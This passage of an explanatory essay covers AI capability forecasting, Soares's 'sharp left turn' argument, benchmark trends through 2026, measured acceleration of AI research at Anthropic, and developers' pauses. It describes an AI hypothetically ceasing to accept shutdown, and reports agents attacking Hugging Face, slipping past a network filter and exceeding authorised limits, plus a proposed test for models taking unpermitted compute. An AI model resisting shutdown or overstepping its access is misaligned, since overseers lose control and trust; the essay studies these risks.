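The reply leaves a practical problem, because a sum with even one wrong digit is useless to anyone who needs the correct answer. A developer who knew that accuracy per digit would rise smoothly would still need to know which tasks depended on it, and how, to predict when a model would become useful.

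Later work supports parts of both positions. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that on some tasks models stayed at chance until their error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even when the scoring allowed partial credit. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) found that giving smaller models extra training on a task made the jump appear earlier, which sometimes made it possible to predict the ability of a model that took four times as much computation to train. Scoring therefore explains only some jumps, and real jumps can sometimes be predicted. None of this research concerns a model's reasons for acting, because the developers decided how large each model would be.

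### Forecasts that were too high

People tell stories of unexpected success more often than they tell of projects that failed or went roughly as planned. In 1955, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a workshop at Dartmouth College for the summer of 1956. They thought ten scientists could make a significant advance in two months on at least one of several problems, including how to make machines use language, form concepts and improve themselves. These problems occupied researchers for decades. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997.

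Forecasts for self-driving cars were also too high. Elon Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Neither happened. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020, so self-driving cars did arrive, but later and in far fewer places than many had predicted.

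Suppose researchers ran 100 projects, of which 15 did much better than expected and 25 did much worse. A book about the 15 would suggest that builders always underestimate their systems. A fair test would need a forecast from the builders before every project and a record of every result. Retellings of the famous successes also tend to omit the failures within them, such as the ten runs that produced no working oscillator.

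The optimistic forecasts and the surprising successes involve somewhat different mistakes. McCarthy and Musk underestimated how long people would take to solve a problem that had been named in advance. Thompson's doubters and the hide-and-seek researchers didn't foresee what a search would find when it could run hundreds of thousands of trials, or many more, with a clear score to improve. The same person can easily make both mistakes, expecting a driverless car too soon and failing to foresee that simulated agents will surf on boxes.

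### Natural selection and human intelligence

The most important case for theory is natural selection, which produced general intelligence without any understanding of it. Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, uses this history to argue that an AI's capabilities will generalise further than its alignment. His reasoning has four steps:

1. Selection favoured apes whose genes spread, whether through their own offspring or their relatives'.
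2. It produced a brain that could do much more than help apes reproduce. People reached the moon although selection had never weeded out bad rocket engineers.
3. People's goals didn't change to match the process that had shaped them. Once they could reason about the spread of their genes, they still ate and had sex for pleasure, and they invented condoms.
4. Training may likewise produce an AI that becomes highly competent far outside its training, while the good behaviour its developers trained into it fails to carry over.

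He calls this moment the "sharp left turn". He expects it because many different tasks reward the same habits of accurate and useful thinking, so training on almost any of them pushes a system towards those habits. No comparable pressure pushes its goals towards the ones its developers want.

In Soares's example, a fictional company trains an AI in many video games and finds that it follows instructions, lets operators remove it from a game and answers moral questions well. When its abilities later spread to the real world, its training in accurate thinking still works, but it is no longer willing to be shut down, because staying active serves its goals. The AI's incentives contribute to this loss of willingness, but the spread of its abilities doesn't depend on them. Soares says he isn't talking about recursive self-improvement, since people outstripped other animals without being able to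 redesign their own brains.

Human evolution shows that a process which rewards something narrow can produce broad abilities, which is the part of the analogy Soares needs for his claim about capabilities. It can't show that builders underestimate their systems, because natural selection had no expectations for people to exceed.

Selection also works much more slowly than training. At 25 years per generation, about 240,000 generations have passed in the roughly six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. During most of that time, much of what an individual learned was lost when they died. Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that human abilities rose so sharply because people began to pass on what they had learned, so each generation could build on the knowledge of the last. AI developers already train models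 on humanity's accumulated writing, so Pope doesn't expect AI abilities to rise as suddenly for the same reason.

Soares had heard a version of this reply and didn't try to refute it in his post. One possible answer is that AI agents still lose much of what they learn when a task ends. If future agents kept their discoveries and shared them widely, they might remove a similar barrier. Developers would probably see the change coming, though, because they would have to provide the memory or at least allow it.

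A reader of Soares's post points out that evolution selected behaviour directly, while an AI could have separate parts for modelling the world, representing what people want and making plans. Developers could then improve its model of the world without retraining its goals. The reader thinks this would help good behaviour carry over, though not nearly enough to solve the problem. The objection also applies only to AIs built this way, and today's language models aren't neatly divided into such parts.

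Another reader argues that even if accurate thinking and the determined pursuit of goals rest on the same underlying logic, an AI might become an excellent scientist long before it resisted being shut down. The reader compares this to the equivalence of matter and energy. Somebody who learned of it before the industrial revolution would have been wrong to conclude that abundant energy would soon let people create abundant matter.

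Soares accepts that people can foresee these problems and adjust how they train AI systems, which natural selection couldn't do. He also concedes that it is inconvenient that he expects little further warning before the turn and doesn't count good answers to moral questions as evidence against his view. He says that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and perhaps so could seeing AI systems pass certain levels of capability without a sharp turn. He hasn't specified those levels, so critics can't easily tell which results would count against his view.

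Unlike the systems in the other cases, humans went on to seek more capability themselves. Natural selection, an outside process with no goals of its own, produced the human brain. But the gains Soares cites, such as flying faster and higher than any bird, came from machines that people built deliberately, long after their brains had reached roughly their present form. People also founded schools and invented writing and computers, often because they expected greater knowledge or skill to help them get something else they wanted.

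This makes it plausible that training could do the same, but it is a single case, and only a species that had gone through such a change could ask how likely it was. Many other animals pursue goals, and some use tools, but selection has acted on them for just as long without producing another species that founds schools.

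## Whether frontier AI has levelled off, and who is improving it

By the autumn of 2026, none of the main measures of frontier AI (the most capable general models of the day) showed a plateau, though some had become hard to interpret because the models were too capable for the tests. Rising scores also don't show who produced the gains, and the best evidence on that comes from inside one company, Anthropic.

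### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI gets round the problem of exhausted tests by combining dozens of them in its Capabilities Index. In the index's statistical model, a system's score on a test depends on the gap between the system's capability, C, and the test's difficulty, D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

Here *a* measures how sharply the test separates weaker systems from stronger ones. Epoch AI chooses the values that best fit all the scores together, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and GPT-5 is 150.

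Suppose a is 0.1. On a test with a difficulty of 130, systems with capabilities of 150, 160 and 170 would score 88%, 95% and 98%, so further gains in capability could raise the score very little. On a test with a difficulty of 170, the same systems would score 12%, 27% and 50%. Because some systems have taken both tests, Epoch AI can put all the systems on one scale and keep measuring improvement after scores on the easier test approach 100%.

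| Model | Release | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

The best score rose by about 41 points in three and a half years. Epoch AI finds that growth sped up by 90% in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning and to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI also finds that the record has risen by a steady 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first of these models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason this way. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that the faster trend began just as people were saying that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, was reaching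 its limits. Even if they were right, another method had already replaced it as the main source of gains.

Steady gains on this index depend on rapidly growing inputs. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that doubling a model's algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If extra computing power helps as much, gaining 14 points a year takes slightly more than three doublings, so developers have to multiply effective compute almost ninefold every year. If they could only triple it, the index would rise by about 7 points a year, which would be a marked slowdown but not a plateau.

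### Time horizons

METR measures progress by a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR estimates this by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures on many tasks of different lengths. The horizon grew from about three and a half minutes for GPT-4 to about three and a half hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

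METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days using its previous set of tasks. The models hadn't changed, but the new tasks raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and lowered those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. The direction of the trend is therefore much more certain than its speed.

METR warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When it tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, it could establish only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. If someone plotted this model and later ones at exactly 16 hours, the graph would show a plateau caused entirely by the test.

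The size of the gain also depends on how reliable the model has to be. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's values for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, released three months apart. The 50% horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, rose from 4.9 to 12 hours, but the 80% horizon rose only from 49 to 70 minutes. Both intervals are wide (the 12 hours could be anything from 5 to 61), so part of the difference may be noise. Still, someone who needed dependable work from these models would have noticed a much smaller gain.

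A related test measures what models can do without writing out any reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's 50% horizon under this restriction is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate can't be more precise because few of the tasks are too hard for Astra. The researchers' earlier median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028.

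### Tests with few questions left

FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Epoch AI later found errors in many FrontierMath problems and published a corrected Tier 4 set of 43. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved all but one of them, and then the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, and no future model can improve much on that score. But mathematics has plenty of harder problems, and OpenAI says in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model has helped to solve some long-open ones.

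ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small game-like environments without instructions. A system has to work out the rules and aim of each one, and people can solve them all. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 63% in September. On the same day, the foundation also recorded a score of 99.9% for Astra running with different software, which included OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. OpenAI reports only the higher score and calls the test saturated. The foundation uses the 63% score to compare Astra with other models, and that score leaves plenty of room for improvement.

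Other tests also leave room for improvement. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that the best model scored 13.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, when the test came out in early 2025, and that Gemini 3.1 later scored 44.7%. The highest score in the table Anthropic published with *Claude Fable 5.2* is 74.2%, but that model could use tools, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. The same table includes the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether an AI can complete real freelance projects to a standard a client would accept. The best score was 41.3%, and the next best was about half that.

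We can tell a saturated test from a plateau in ability by checking whether the same models are improving on tests that leave room for higher scores. In 2026, they were still improving on such tests. These tests cover only work that somebody can mark, so they can't rule out a plateau in abilities that nobody measures well.

Unlike most benchmarks, revenue has no maximum score. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. However, combined growth can speed up even if no company's growth does. Suppose one company earns 10 and triples its revenue every year, while another earns 1 and grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue would rise from 11 to 40 in the first year, or 3.6-fold, and then to 190 in the second, or almost fivefold. Todd sees this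 pattern in the real figures, because fast-growing Anthropic makes up more of the total each year.

### Forecasts of a plateau

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before GPT-4 appeared. Read as a forecast that test scores would soon stop rising, it was badly wrong. But Marcus also argued that deep learning systems don't reason reliably and need explicit symbols to do so, and higher scores don't settle whether he was right about that. In September 2026 he still disputed that GPT-6 Astra was a general intelligence.

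Many researchers have similar doubts. In a survey published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in 2025, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The computer scientist Yann LeCun said in September 2026 that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Both views are compatible with years of further progress, because a method can keep improving and still fall short of that level. Developers have also changed their methods since the survey, so the 76% could still be right about the earlier methods even if AGI arrives.

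The philosopher Toby Ord made a forecast that is easier to test. In a 2026 discussion of his essays on AI and computing power, he said he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+". The straight line up to September 2026 doesn't count against his forecast, which starts in 2027. If the index rose by 7 points that year instead of 14, that would support his forecast.

Experts' recent forecasts of AI progress have tended to be too low. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with strong forecasting records, said in 2026 that benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration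 until it saw Anthropic's data.

Not all forecasts have moved in the same direction. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date for "weakly general AI" moved later, reaching August 2028 by July 2026. That question requires a single system to pass several tests, including a demanding conversation test and the game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Forecasters may therefore have moved the date both because they expected slower progress and because they doubted that anybody would run all the tests on one system.

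### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is a direct attempt to measure who does AI research and development. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, the company said that the share of its own R&D that Claude "leads", under human supervision, had risen from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models for these ratings, which is a weakness because language models tend to favour their own work.

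Claude's share of the work could also rise without people doing any less. Suppose Anthropic's staff lead 100 projects, and Claude then takes on 35 small ones that nobody would otherwise have had time for. If every project counted equally in the ratings, Claude would lead 26% of the work, even though the staff's own projects were no further along.

thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd's projection from Anthropic's figures that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The date depends heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line through the February and August figures reaches 51% in February 2027. An S-curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and flattens near 100%, would reach about 92% by the same month. Supervision might not fall at either rate, because a model can lead more of the work while people still check all of it.

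Results from OpenAI give less sign of a rapid change. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), reads the company's scores on real research tasks as flat. Models can do a rising share of the work even if their scores on a fixed set of tasks stay flat, since staff can hand over more of what models already do well. But if models weren't getting better at research, the gains from handing over work would end once staff had handed over everything the models could do.

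### Whether Anthropic's pace has doubled

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the company can reach it by making two years of progress in one year, provided automation plausibly accounts for much of the speedup and the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration. Doubling every researcher's output wouldn't be enough by itself, because progress also depends on computing power and other inputs. In its August risk report, Anthropic said its pace of progress had less than doubled. In September it still found no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI.

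METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between 12 August and 29 October 2026. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true factor was closer to 1.3 or 3. The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

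Epoch AI's straight line is based on released models from every developer, while METR studied only Anthropic's models and included some the company hadn't released, so the two results need not conflict. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three such unreleased models between July and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's factor falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, and other choices in the analysis give factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

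The estimated acceleration depends heavily on the baseline. If Anthropic used to gain 10 points a year and now gains 19, its pace has risen by a factor of 1.9. If 10 was unusually low for a company with its resources, and 13.5 would have been normal, the factor is only 1.4. METR lists an unusually slow start among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration, along with the index's focus on tasks that are easy to check. METR may also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months.

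METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace had doubled, for example, it would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and AI would be responsible for 40% of its present progress. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* adds that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but can't explain why it lasted.

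Anthropic's staff report much larger effects. In informal polls, users of its best internal model estimated on average that it made them 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR had made similar objections and also criticised the small sample and the framing of the questions.

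Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that the redactions kept other developers from learning how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That may be a good reason to withhold the evidence, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement, and METR's own researchers disagreed about how to interpret what they saw.

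On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold. Zinner points out that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't seem to have met the threshold. The two statements are consistent because the threshold covers expected as well as observed acceleration. METR had concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

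Even a confirmed doubling wouldn't show that progress feeds on itself. If a company used to gain 10 points a year and now gains 20 every year, its progress is faster but no longer accelerating. If progress fed on itself, the yearly gain would keep rising, perhaps to 30 and then 45, even if no other inputs grew. About a year of faster progress is too short to distinguish these cases. METR saw no bottleneck to further progress over the next twelve months, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and isn't confident in that conclusion.

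### Pauses that developers chose

Developers can also stop progress themselves. After OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, it paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August 2026. In September, after an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, the company said it would pause training of its most capable models. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page now lists GPT-6.2 Astra as the newer model, so the halt to releases didn't last long.

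Anthropic announced a delay of its own on 30 November. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company has put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He says no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Google, by contrast, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

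These pauses may be too short to show up on a graph of released models. At 14 points a year, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points on Epoch AI's index, less than the uncertainty in a typical model's score. A longer pause could produce a flat stretch that would be easy to mistake for diminishing returns, even though each hour of research was still as productive as before. It also wouldn't be the plateau that Salib predicts, because people would have made the decision to hold back.

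Anthropic also now waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier for research on later models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If the wait were 90 days for every new model, there could be at most four generations in a year, however fast the models worked, and people would have those 90 days to study each one.

### What the record reveals about the models' own incentives

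If Anthropic's pace doubled, that would not show whether Claude wanted a better successor or was simply doing the work its users gave it. Anthropic decides to build each model, pays for the computers and chooses what the research is for. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Anthropic also has its own reasons to want better models. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi describes the company as racing towards superintelligence partly to set an example of responsible practice for its rivals.

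If AI accounts for most of the recent acceleration, Anthropic's models can't be refusing to help build their successors, or sabotaging the research, on a large scale. That is some evidence against applying Salib's argument to today's systems. But Salib was writing about AIs with goals to protect, and a model that mostly carries out short research tasks may have no such goals.

Evidence that models have an incentive to improve would have to come from what they do without being asked. Suppose Claude ran 500 experiments on its own successor and 500 equally difficult ones on a weather-forecasting model, and in each it could take spare computing time that it had no permission to use. If it took the extra time in 60 of the successor experiments and 10 of the others, it would seem to care about the successor and not just about finishing its tasks. If it did so equally often in both, concern for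 the successor wouldn't explain its behaviour.

Anthropic may soon have better records for investigating this. Zinner reports that the company's policy calls for an "eyes on everything" system, which would log critical AI development work and use AI to look for concerning behaviour by people and AI systems. The logs could show whether a model had diverted computing time to its successor or changed an experiment without permission.
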